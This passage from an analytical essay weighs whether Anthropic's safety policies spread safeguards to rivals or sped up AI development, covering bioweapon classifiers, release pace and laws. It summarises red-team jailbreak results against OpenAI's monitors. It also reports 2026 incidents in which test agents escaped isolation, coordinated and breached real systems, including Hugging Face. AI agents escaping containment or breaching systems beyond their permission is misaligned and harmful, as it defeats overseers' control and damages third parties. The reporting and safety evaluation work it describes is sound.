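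xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but published its model card only in August. The card described filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons. Meta is harder to place. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* is a policy and not a record of what Meta ran. In 2025 Meta distributed its Llama models as downloadable weights. A company can't run a monitor on copies that sit on other people's computers, so Meta couldn't have adopted this safeguard for those models without changing how it released them.

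ChatGPT agent came eight weeks after ASL-3, and Deep Think came ten weeks after. Rivals' first frameworks had taken three months or more to follow Anthropic's. A supporter of the influence account could say the shorter gap shows that Anthropic's influence had grown. The common-cause account also predicts a short gap, because it holds that three companies had trained similar models and ran into the same danger at about the same time.

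### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

In its post announcing the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says one of the policy's successes is that some companies adopted bioweapon classifiers "in a similar vein" to its own. It doesn't name them.

OpenAI is the company most likely to have followed Anthropic, but Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 can't have prompted OpenAI's first monitor, which came five weeks earlier. The system card for o3 and o4-mini describes that monitor as similar to one OpenAI already used for image generation (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic might still have influenced OpenAI earlier, since OpenAI's staff could have read Anthropic's 2023 definition of ASL-3 and its paper on Constitutional Classifiers, which came out in early February 2025, about ten weeks before o3.

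By July the two companies' defences looked much alike. Anthropic uses fast classifiers that block content during a conversation and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards, and it exempts some users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also scans conversations to find accounts to ban and plans exemptions for vetted customers. Both companies offer bounties to outsiders who find universal jailbreaks.

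Any engineer who wanted to filter a chatbot without using much compute would probably put a fast check before a slow one. The bounty is a more specific resemblance, but OpenAI doesn't cite Anthropic's version, and researchers were already using the term "universal jailbreak". Anthropic said it hoped its detailed report would help others build similar protections, so a rival crediting its design to that report would be strong evidence of influence, but none of the system cards in the table credits a rival's design.

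OpenAI's change of label between April and July is more informative. An outside review of the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, found that the agent performed much like o3 in OpenAI's evaluations. Yet OpenAI had placed o3 below High and then treated the agent as High. If the label depended only on measured capability, both models should have received the same label. Something else probably changed in those three months. One candidate is Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 without proof that Claude Opus 4 needed it, which had shown that a company could take this step and keep selling its model.

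OpenAI may have changed the label for other reasons. Transformer reported that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on certain tests. OpenAI's framework also forbids releasing a High model until the safeguards are sufficient, so it may have waited to use the label until they were ready. If the change of label was one and a half times as likely if OpenAI was following Anthropic as if it wasn't, a 50% belief in influence would rise to 60%.

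The simplest version of the common-cause account, in which each company acts when its own model crosses its own threshold, doesn't fit well either. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) predicted that upcoming models would reach the High capability level, and said that o3 already had early versions of the safeguards despite being below it. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says that it applies safeguards before its models reach their thresholds. But OpenAI says that running the safeguards early helped it improve the technology and the human review behind them, and Anthropic gives almost the same reason for activating ASL-3 before it was sure it had to. Companies that expect to need difficult safeguards soon will want to practise, whatever their rivals do.

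When OpenAI issued its June warning, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) also mentioned the precautions Anthropic had introduced the month before. After the agent's launch, *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommended OpenAI's approach as a model for other developers, citing its willingness to use the High label without definitive evidence. Anthropic had made the same kind of choice eight weeks earlier. A third company that adopted the practice on that recommendation would be following OpenAI, and it would take a careful history to determine whether Anthropic deserved any of the credit.

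The security half of ASL-3 provides weaker evidence that other companies copied Anthropic. Anthropic says it protects its model weights with more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, stealing them would take a long time, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice. OpenAI's June post also mentions controls on outgoing data but doesn't describe them. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the matching threshold in Google's framework requires only the second of RAND's five security levels, which is aimed at opportunistic professional attackers. If Google followed Anthropic, it followed the filters more closely than the security.

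Outsiders can't check much of this. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's system card, complains that the company didn't say whether it had the security controls that High requires, and adds that such a claim would be nearly impossible to disprove from outside. Embedded evaluators might eventually help.

### What the RSP changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky believes that, without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks for the weapons-related uses that its classifiers target. His account is the best evidence that a written policy produced a working safeguard.

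Karnofsky's explanation is mostly about organisation. Researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers largely because the RSP put pressure on them to make the models hard to jailbreak. But engineers also had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide on exemptions, and persuade the companies that resell Claude to run the same filters. These people had different managers and other priorities. They had a reason to cooperate because Anthropic had publicly announced the goal and made an officer responsible for it. Karnofsky thinks that otherwise some teams would probably have cared and others wouldn't, and the gaps would have left the models easy to jailbreak.

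Publishing a report on the safeguards also helped. He has often heard colleagues respond to a proposed change to the classifiers by pointing out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

Karnofsky led the work on the RSP, so he has an interest in concluding that it mattered. But he says he is unsure whether this goal was worth the effort, and that the RSP's effect on security was mixed, since it may have drawn attention away from less glamorous protections. He thinks the policy worked best when its target was ambitious but achievable. When Anthropic turned to ASL-4, the goals seemed so daunting and abstract that the urgency disappeared. These admissions make his main claim more credible.

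Even if he is entirely right, this shows only that the RSP made Anthropic build its own safeguards. Evidence of a race to the top would also have to show that a rival's framework led it to build safeguards in the same way, and that the rival adopted that framework because of Anthropic.

OpenAI's first monitor counts against the first of these claims. OpenAI's framework may have encouraged the company to prepare, but it didn't require the monitor, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the framework's High threshold.

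### The zone of ambiguity

The table of dates also shows that all three companies added their strongest safeguards without deciding that the model needed them. Anthropic attributes this to a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because making a weapon also takes equipment, materials and practical skill that a written test can't measure.

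The obvious way to get better evidence is to watch novices work in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. More than nine months after ASL-3 began, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Google has the same difficulty. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial. It included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already out of date when Google used the results to assess Gemini 3 Pro. When developers share evidence like this, their decisions are no longer independent, and one result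 could change several developers' decisions at once without any of them copying Anthropic.

A declared safety level is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is or how careful its developer has been. Two companies could have identical models and each think there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed the capability threshold for stricter safeguards. If one company applies the stricter level whenever it can't rule out a crossing, and the other applies it only when a crossing is more likely than not, they will declare different levels for the same model on the same evidence.

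In August 2025, Google couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached its first critical level for weapons assistance. By November, it had concluded that Deep Think hadn't. In between, Google had revised its framework so that the level depended on expected real-world harm and no longer mainly on what the model could do. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory-biology questions, yet it fell below even the early alert that Deep Think had set off. Google says the revised framework is better calibrated to real harm, and it may be. But anyone going by these labels would have concluded that the newer model was less dangerous, when the main change was to the definition.

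Google kept the safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, they were still active on the next version in 2026. Google's safeguards were therefore steadier than its declarations, which is a good reason to compare companies by their safeguards. In April 2026 Google also added a lower set of "tracked" capability levels, so its labels will change meaning again.

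Anthropic also cites the ambiguity to explain why its thresholds mostly failed to build a consensus about risks. A company that says only that it can't rule out a danger has little evidence to persuade governments or rivals.

### How well the safeguards work

Most of the published test results come from OpenAI, which chose what to publish. Before releasing o3, it had people spend about a thousand hours trying to extract dangerous biological help. They flagged 309 unsafe conversations, and in a simulation the monitor caught all but four of them (98.7%).

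OpenAI didn't simulate attackers who change their approach after the monitor blocks them, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. Even an attacker who didn't adapt would have about a 48% chance of getting through at least once in 50 independent attempts, if each had a 1.3% chance of success. But the monitor would also catch that person dozens of times. OpenAI expects that doing serious harm would take weeks or months of persistent use, so banning accounts may matter as much as blocking answers.

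For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a harder set, which included jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version. The monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms to miss less dangerous content. The 98.7% and 84% figures come from different test sets, so they don't show that the monitor got worse.

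Outsiders tested the system as well:

- The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them. The institute could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy text, which real attackers couldn't, so its success doesn't mean that a stranger would have found the same attacks.
- FAR.AI, a research non-profit, spent 40 hours on the agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which got past some layers of defence. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring, which could be a single point of failure. It also judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably.
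- Sixteen specialists with relevant doctorates sent in 179 conversations, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed these before release or decided on review that the content was allowed.

These results suggest that the safeguards make misuse harder but that skilled people can still get past them. OpenAI also tested whether the agent, with its safeguards on, would help novices answer questions about making abrin, a plant toxin, and anthrax. Average scores went from 44.7% to 50.5% for abrin and from 37.8% to 36.9% for anthrax. The study was only large enough to detect a big effect.

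No comparable set of tests covers every developer. FAR.AI's remark about other models comes closest to a ranking, and it puts an OpenAI system ahead, although Anthropic had activated its own safeguards two months earlier. FAR.AI doesn't say in its summary whether Claude Opus 4 was among the models it compared. To measure whether rivals were catching up with Anthropic, someone would have to attack every company's models each year, using the same methods and the same number of hours.

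Such a comparison would matter because a person looking for help with a weapon can choose the least protected model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise says that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real systems without permission. The July break-in at Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking ability. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April. One of the models, Mythos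 5, produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The biological safeguards check conversations with users for dangerous content. They didn't fail in these incidents, because the incidents happened during a company's own testing, where the safeguards had no role. A developer could have met every standard it set for released models and still had such an incident. Holding a model back from customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos earlier in the year, doesn't prevent these incidents either.

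By mid-2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had broadly similar filters for biological weapons, but the industry had no equally dependable standard for containing agents during tests. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard mainly covered model theft by outsiders, and OpenAI's framework applied its safeguards during development only to Critical models.

Ranking the companies by their incidents would reward any company that tests less or discloses less. The incidents do count against the idea that rivals needed only to follow Anthropic's example, because Anthropic had the same kind of failure. A rival that had copied its testing practices exactly would have copied the weakness too. For this danger, a race to the top would have needed someone to set a better standard first.

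## Release pace and the speed of development

A safeguard helps only if it is ready before the danger it guards against. Some people argue that Anthropic has accelerated AI development, leaving everyone less time to prepare. They may mean that companies release models more often, test them for less time, overtake each other more quickly, or improve their models faster. These changes don't always happen together, and the evidence on each is different.

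### Four measures of speed

The time between major releases depends on what counts as major. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the interval between whole-number versions fell from 29 months to 13. But OpenAI also released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If those count, the average interval in that period was already about six months. Anthropic took nearly eight months to get from Claude 2 to Claude 3. According to Tech Trenches, it released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models seven weeks later, on 9 November.

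Companies have commercial reasons to release often. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its last reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. And a company that releases a year's progress in five small steps looks faster than one that releases it all at once, though both end the year with equally capable models.

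Testing time is closer to what critics worry about. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models, when it had once allowed months, including six for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said automated tests had made its work more efficient. Both explanations could be right. The newspaper didn't single out Anthropic as the source of the pressure, and by then OpenAI also faced competition from Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

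The number of days is also a crude measure, because a long test is no use if it can't detect anything. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in its models' abilities, which made it less confident in its assessment of the risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also told investors new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time.

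Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 lead changes between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. If a company now tested a model for as long as OpenAI tested GPT-4, the lead would typically change three or four times before testing finished. The 2013 race model predicts that companies will be less cautious when leads are this short.

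Lead changes show how close the competitors are, not how fast they are all moving. In an invented example, Google leads with a score of 140, Anthropic passes it with 144, OpenAI reaches 146, Anthropic reaches 151 and Google finishes on 153. The lead changes four times. Without Anthropic's two models it would have changed only twice, but the best score would still have risen from 140 to 153. Anyone could run this check on real scores, but it would miss any effect Anthropic had on its rivals' schedules, so it could measure only Anthropic's direct contribution.

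The last measure is the growth of capability. Epoch combines many tests into a single index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year compared with an implied 8. A later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress sped up once and has held roughly steady since.

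The steadiness is a little awkward for the acceleration account, because Anthropic became a much stronger competitor during those two years. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that it had pulled ahead of OpenAI where it mattered. If competing with a strong Anthropic makes everyone faster, the trend might have steepened again. (It might also have flattened without Anthropic, and nobody can rule that out.)

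One measurement does show a second speed-up, but it covers only Anthropic. METR worked inside the company from August to October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If that is right, the models would have been improving only about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier without AI's help. Tech Trenches, which summarises these findings, adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

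METR's and Epoch's results don't necessarily conflict. Epoch scores the models that companies release, and what METR saw inside Anthropic in the autumn may not have reached the market yet. If it does, and Anthropic is in the lead at the time, the frontier will move faster because of Anthropic, even if no rival reacts.

### Why Claude 3 probably didn't cause the 2024 speed-up

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, and Epoch's trend turned upward in April. The timing alone is very weak evidence against Anthropic, though it looks bad.

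A rival could not have trained a new model in response that fast. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, according to the Anthropic prospectus described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The models that other companies released that spring must already have been in training or finished when Claude 3 came out. In a few weeks, a rival could at most have changed its release date.

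A one-time shift in release dates can't explain a trend that stays steeper for years. Suppose Claude 3 led rivals to release all their later models three months earlier than planned. At the old rate of 8 points a year, this would put the best score about 2 points above the old trend. By December 2025, 20 months after the break, the best score was about 12 points above it, or about a year and a half of progress at the old rate. To explain that gap, Claude 3 would have had to speed up rivals' research year after year. It might have contributed by attracting investment, but every other successful model attracted investment too.

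Other companies also launched models around the time of the speed-up. Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February, Meta released Llama 3 in April, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. Anyone who attributes the speed-up to Claude 3 because of its date needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to Llama 3.

OpenAI's o1 is a more plausible cause of the break than Claude 3. Previewed in September 2024, o1 was the first widely used reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Other companies soon built their own. o1 came five months after the estimated date of the break, but if a researcher fits two straight lines that have to meet, a jump in September can move the estimated turning point back toward the spring. Claude 3 doesn't seem to have prompted OpenAI's work on o1, because press reports about an early form of it, then called Q*, date from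 November 2023.

Computing power grew quickly throughout. Second Thoughts estimates that the world's installed capacity for AI doubles every seven months, and that more efficient algorithms add to this. Steady growth explains fast progress better than it explains a sudden change in pace, so reasoning models probably account for more of that change.

The case against Claude 3 therefore has to rest on evidence that a rival changed its plans because of it.

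### Evidence that rivals do react

Evidence like this exists for other launches. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman responded to DeepSeek's R1 model in a post on X, saying that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Nobody at OpenAI or Google appears to have said anything similar about Claude 3.

The most damaging example for Anthropic is from 2022, before it had a product. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and told staff to launch one within weeks, which became ChatGPT. If the report is right, Anthropic may have sped up the field before Claude was on sale. The rumours may have brought the launch forward only slightly, since OpenAI already planned to release GPT-4 early the next year. But ChatGPT's success set off a rush of investment, so even a few months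 could have mattered. A rumour that Google was developing a chatbot might have had the same effect.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Second Thoughts mentions speculation that OpenAI rushed out GPT-5.5 that spring without much polish, at a time when Anthropic had seemed to be ahead. Even if that is true, a lack of polish doesn't imply a lack of safety testing.

There is better evidence that Anthropic has reacted to OpenAI than the reverse. On 19 September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that Anthropic was considering a launch to counter OpenAI's momentum since GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 came out three days later, ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic must have had the model nearly ready, and nothing in the report suggests that it cut any tests. Still, if Anthropic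 times launches to counter OpenAI, OpenAI probably sometimes does the same to counter Anthropic.

### The 2024 debate about Claude 3

Many people concerned about AI safety objected to the release of Claude 3, partly because some had understood that Anthropic planned to stay behind the frontier. One forum writer thought the complaint about "race dynamics" combined several different arguments, and tried to separate them.

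The writer first distinguished two ways a rival could cut back on safety. It could test its next model less, or it could move people and chips from alignment research to making models more capable. If OpenAI released its next model three months early, the writer thought it was unlikely to cut training short, because the model would have to be better than Claude 3. OpenAI might cut safety testing or product testing instead. The writer wasn't worried that the next model would cause a catastrophe, but thought that a shorter test could set a precedent for later models that were dangerous. But a botched launch might make the company more careful next time if it caused a backlash.

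The writer said it would be alarming if OpenAI reassigned its alignment teams or the computing power it had promised them, but that outsiders would have heard about it. Two months later, in May 2024, OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which it had promised 20% of the computing power it had then secured. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and joined Anthropic that same month, said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". This is the kind of event the writer feared, but Leike's complaint was about OpenAI's own priorities and he didn't mention Claude.

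The other distinction was between racing and leaked know-how. A rival that races gives up safety work to move faster, while one that learns something from Anthropic can move faster without giving up anything. The writer thought this could happen if outsiders worked out a model's design from its responses to queries, if employees talked or changed jobs, or if rivals saw from a model's new ability which research was worth pursuing. The last seemed the most plausible. Knowing that something can be done is sometimes enough to work out how. When OpenAI released a model that could insert text into the middle of a document, an outsider guessed that it had moved the middle passages of its training documents to the end.

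The writer doubted that Claude 3 contained anything OpenAI didn't know, and guessed that at worst it brought advanced AI three months closer. They concluded that the release probably hadn't made OpenAI move sooner, and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier had pushed OpenAI to do more alignment research and make more commitments. They conceded that this influence would be bad if Anthropic had popularised safety work that doesn't work.

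Some of these guesses have held up better than others. The writer didn't consider the leak that now seems to matter most, which is other developers training on a model's answers. Second Thoughts suggests that Chinese developers follow the American frontier closely enough, partly by this method, that their progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. If so, any speed Anthropic adds at the frontier also speeds up companies that never had to race it. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, and Second Thoughts estimates about 8. Epoch estimates that freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are about 4 months behind the best closed ones.

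The writer also thought the size of a lead mattered. Claude 3 was only slightly ahead, so OpenAI had little reason to change its plans, but a model that matched what OpenAI expected to have most of a year later might have made it reconsider. According to Amodei, Mythos gave Anthropic a lead of several months in early 2026. For anyone with access to OpenAI's internal documents, the spring of 2026 is therefore a better place to start than the spring of 2024.

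### When Anthropic held back

Against all this, Anthropic can point to times when it slowed down.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the first Claude | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Safety research on the model |
| General release of Mythos-class models | February to June 2026 | Internal use, and access for partners in cyber defence |
| Pretraining of the next flagship model | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | Smaller-scale research and product launches |
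| Use of each new frontier model to build its successors | 14 days after training | Alignment, security and safety work |

Anthropic explained the first delay in March 2023. It said it had trained Claude in spring 2022, chosen to use it for safety research, and begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Even then, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that the first version went only to users Anthropic approved, and the public had to wait for Claude 2 in July. The delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might otherwise have had the first popular chatbot. But if the Atlantic's report is right, it didn't prevent a race, because OpenAI reacted to what it thought Anthropic was about to do and had no way of knowing that Anthropic was holding back.

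In April, Nolan (2026) reported in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that Mythos was the first model Anthropic had publicly judged too risky to release. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. This was eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, so the delay gave defenders a useful but temporary head start.

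Keeping a model from customers doesn't slow down the company that made it. While Mythos was unreleased, Anthropic's own engineers could use it, and Second Thoughts expected this early access to help the leaders pull further ahead. Anthropic had also announced the model and its record scores on programming tests, so rivals knew what was possible. The delay therefore reduced the danger from misuse much more than it reduced the pressure to race. In August Anthropic said it had a stronger internal model and no current plans to release it, which is another reason not to judge a company's speed by its release dates.

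The pretraining delay is different because it affects development itself. It first became public in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed the delay among the risks to investors. The company had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. It warned that such measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors.

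Amodei's essay five weeks later gave the dates and added alignment as a reason for the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that a security incident did not cause the delay. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch's figures support him, since the median leader stays in front for only slightly longer than that. Six weeks of progress equals a little under 2 points on Epoch's index.

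Anthropic also reassigned staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already left teams such as pretraining and reinforcement learning for safety and security projects before more than 100 others were moved. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so the larger group is about 2% of the company, though probably a bigger share of the people who build its models. A rival could confirm a staffing change more easily than a change to a private schedule, because researchers talk and change jobs.

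The 14-day rule targets the process that METR measured, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. The restriction is mild. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every seven weeks, its researchers couldn't use the newest one for capabilities work about 29% of the time, but they could still use the previous one and would lose only the improvement between the two. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary rule. The rule also seems at odds with the S-1. As Mowshowitz reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

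### Whether outsiders can check the delays

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the dates. This matters even if Anthropic did move the start of pretraining, as the S-1 suggests, because large training runs often slip when chips arrive late or an experiment fails. If Anthropic would not have started until December anyway, waiting until January for safety reasons delayed it by much less than six weeks. Anthropic itself may not know when it would otherwise have started.

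The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches points out that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone will log which jobs use a new model during those two weeks. Anthropic could address both problems fairly easily. It could tell its embedded evaluators the planned start date of each large run when it sets the date, and let them report later on what happened. The evaluators could also check a sample of the jobs that ran during the 14 days.

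Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic's warnings about AI in 2026 repeatedly came close to a product launch or a step toward the share sale, though it concedes that it can't prove anyone timed them. This argument has the same weakness as blaming Claude 3 for the speed-up in April 2024. If a company releases a model every seven weeks, every date is within 25 days of a launch.

### Whether any rival slowed in turn

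OpenAI slowed down in 2026, but mostly before Anthropic's pretraining delay. It paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), it also paused training and evaluation of its strongest models to work on safety, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If the order of events showed who influenced whom, Anthropic would have been following OpenAI.

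Each company more likely reacted to its own accidents. Anthropic, too, suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments after its models got out of their test systems. OpenAI's September pause came in the same month as Amodei's first essay on pacing, which could support the influence account, but OpenAI's agents had just attacked someone else's computers, and that was reason enough to pause and investigate.

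The November delay is a cleaner test because Amodei says no incident prompted it. When UA.News compared the two companies' announcements on 3 December, only Anthropic's included a postponed training run, which is unsurprising because only three days had passed.

The most informative response would be OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopting something like the 14-day rule, because it requires a small sacrifice, concerns work that customers never see, and isn't yet required by any government. A matching delay to a training run would also be some evidence that Anthropic's example spreads restraint, unless the rival had just had an accident of its own. If neither has happened by the time Anthropic starts pretraining, that will be some evidence that its example doesn't spread restraint, and the evidence will be stronger if Anthropic extends the delay and its rivals keep going.

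## Laws and government agreements

A law can make a company adopt a practice even if the company has no interest in Anthropic's example. Competition for recruits and customers mostly affects companies that want the same ones, while a law affects anyone who operates where it applies. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act, but it still has to comply with the act.

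Anthropic claims that voluntary frameworks, including its RSP, helped inform SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the EU code. This claim is modest and almost certainly true. In *Policy on AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei makes the stronger claim that Anthropic's support helped pass SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, an Illinois law.

Anthropic is less happy with the federal government. It says policy has shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that government engagement on safety isn't happening "organically" as AI becomes more capable.

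A law is evidence that the strategy worked only if it would otherwise have been weaker, passed later or not passed at all. A law that is weaker because of what Anthropic asked for can count against the company.

### What the laws require

| Rule | Main duties for the largest developers | What it adds to voluntary frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Incident reports to the state within 15 days, whistleblower protection, fines of up to $1 million per violation |
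| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as SB 53 | Incident reports within 72 hours, a new state office |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Undergo independent audits | The audits themselves |
| EU code of practice | Assess severe risks and proceed only if they are acceptable | Oversight by the EU's AI Office, and a fixed list of risks to assess |

The main duty in SB 53 and RAISE, publishing a safety framework, copies existing practice, since twelve developers already had frameworks by December 2025. The laws added enforcement, but California's is weak. Its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every 12 minutes at its 2026 rate of revenue. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue, or about $1 billion for Anthropic based on the first nine months of 2026 alone.

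Illinois's SB 315 went further on outside review than Anthropic's own policy. Under the February 2026 rewrite of the RSP, Anthropic must get outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances, and it said its models at the time didn't yet require it. If Anthropic did help pass SB 315, it supported a stricter rule for everyone than the one it had set for itself. That would be better evidence for the strategy than its support for SB 53, which required little of Anthropic.

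The EU code also departs from what companies were doing. It requires developers to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The RSP had no threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework three months before the code came out, so the drafters can't have taken the manipulation requirement from either company.

Many people outside Anthropic shaped these rules. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. Their 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and State Senator Scott Wiener built SB 53 around similar ideas. Encode, the advocacy group where Nathan Calvin works, co-sponsored the bill. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul had RAISE rewritten to resemble SB 53 before she signed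 it. Independent experts, with Yoshua Bengio among the chairs, drafted the EU code, and about a thousand participants commented on it.

New York's RAISE Act is not independent evidence of Anthropic's influence, because its resemblance to SB 53 reflects that influence only if Anthropic shaped SB 53. Anthropic's direct part in RAISE is also less clear than Amodei's essay suggests. In June 2025 his co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill as too broad and a possible risk to smaller companies, although Anthropic welcomed the final version that December.

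### Why lawmakers copy what companies already do

Karnofsky, who led the RSP rewrite, gives the most convincing explanation of how a voluntary policy could lead to a law. In his experience of policy discussions, lawmakers care a lot about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry, so they will find it much easier to require something that developers already do. When he helped develop scaling policies in 2023, he hoped that voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and thought they might be the best anyone could get if it was weak.

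If he is right, a cheap safeguard that several companies have adopted can become law fairly easily through this mechanism, but a long pause or security against state-backed thieves can't, because no company does either. Karnofsky says no regulation has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain circumstances.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post disagreed, pointing out that the EU code tells developers to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. That does look like a conditional pause, but each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. How much the rule restrains developers therefore depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a company's judgement, so Karnofsky may still be right about its effect.

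Shortly after the February rewrite, another commenter, who had publicly defended scaling policies, said the case for them had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation. The commenter now thought this was extremely unlikely and that people should put less weight on the policies. The prospects for regulation have since improved because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They are expected to change the regulatory landscape when they take control in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

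A failed bill in Utah shows that voluntary frameworks aren't enough to produce a law. HB 286 closely resembled SB 53. It required published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days, and it put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told a Utah Senate leader in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and that it died in the Senate. The same companies had the same frameworks when Illinois passed a law and when Utah didn't, so something else must explain the difference, and in Utah it was probably the White House's opposition.

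Comparing the states where Anthropic lobbied with those where it didn't would overstate its influence. A company with limited staff will lobby where it expects to win, so the comparison would count laws that were going to pass anyway as its successes.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

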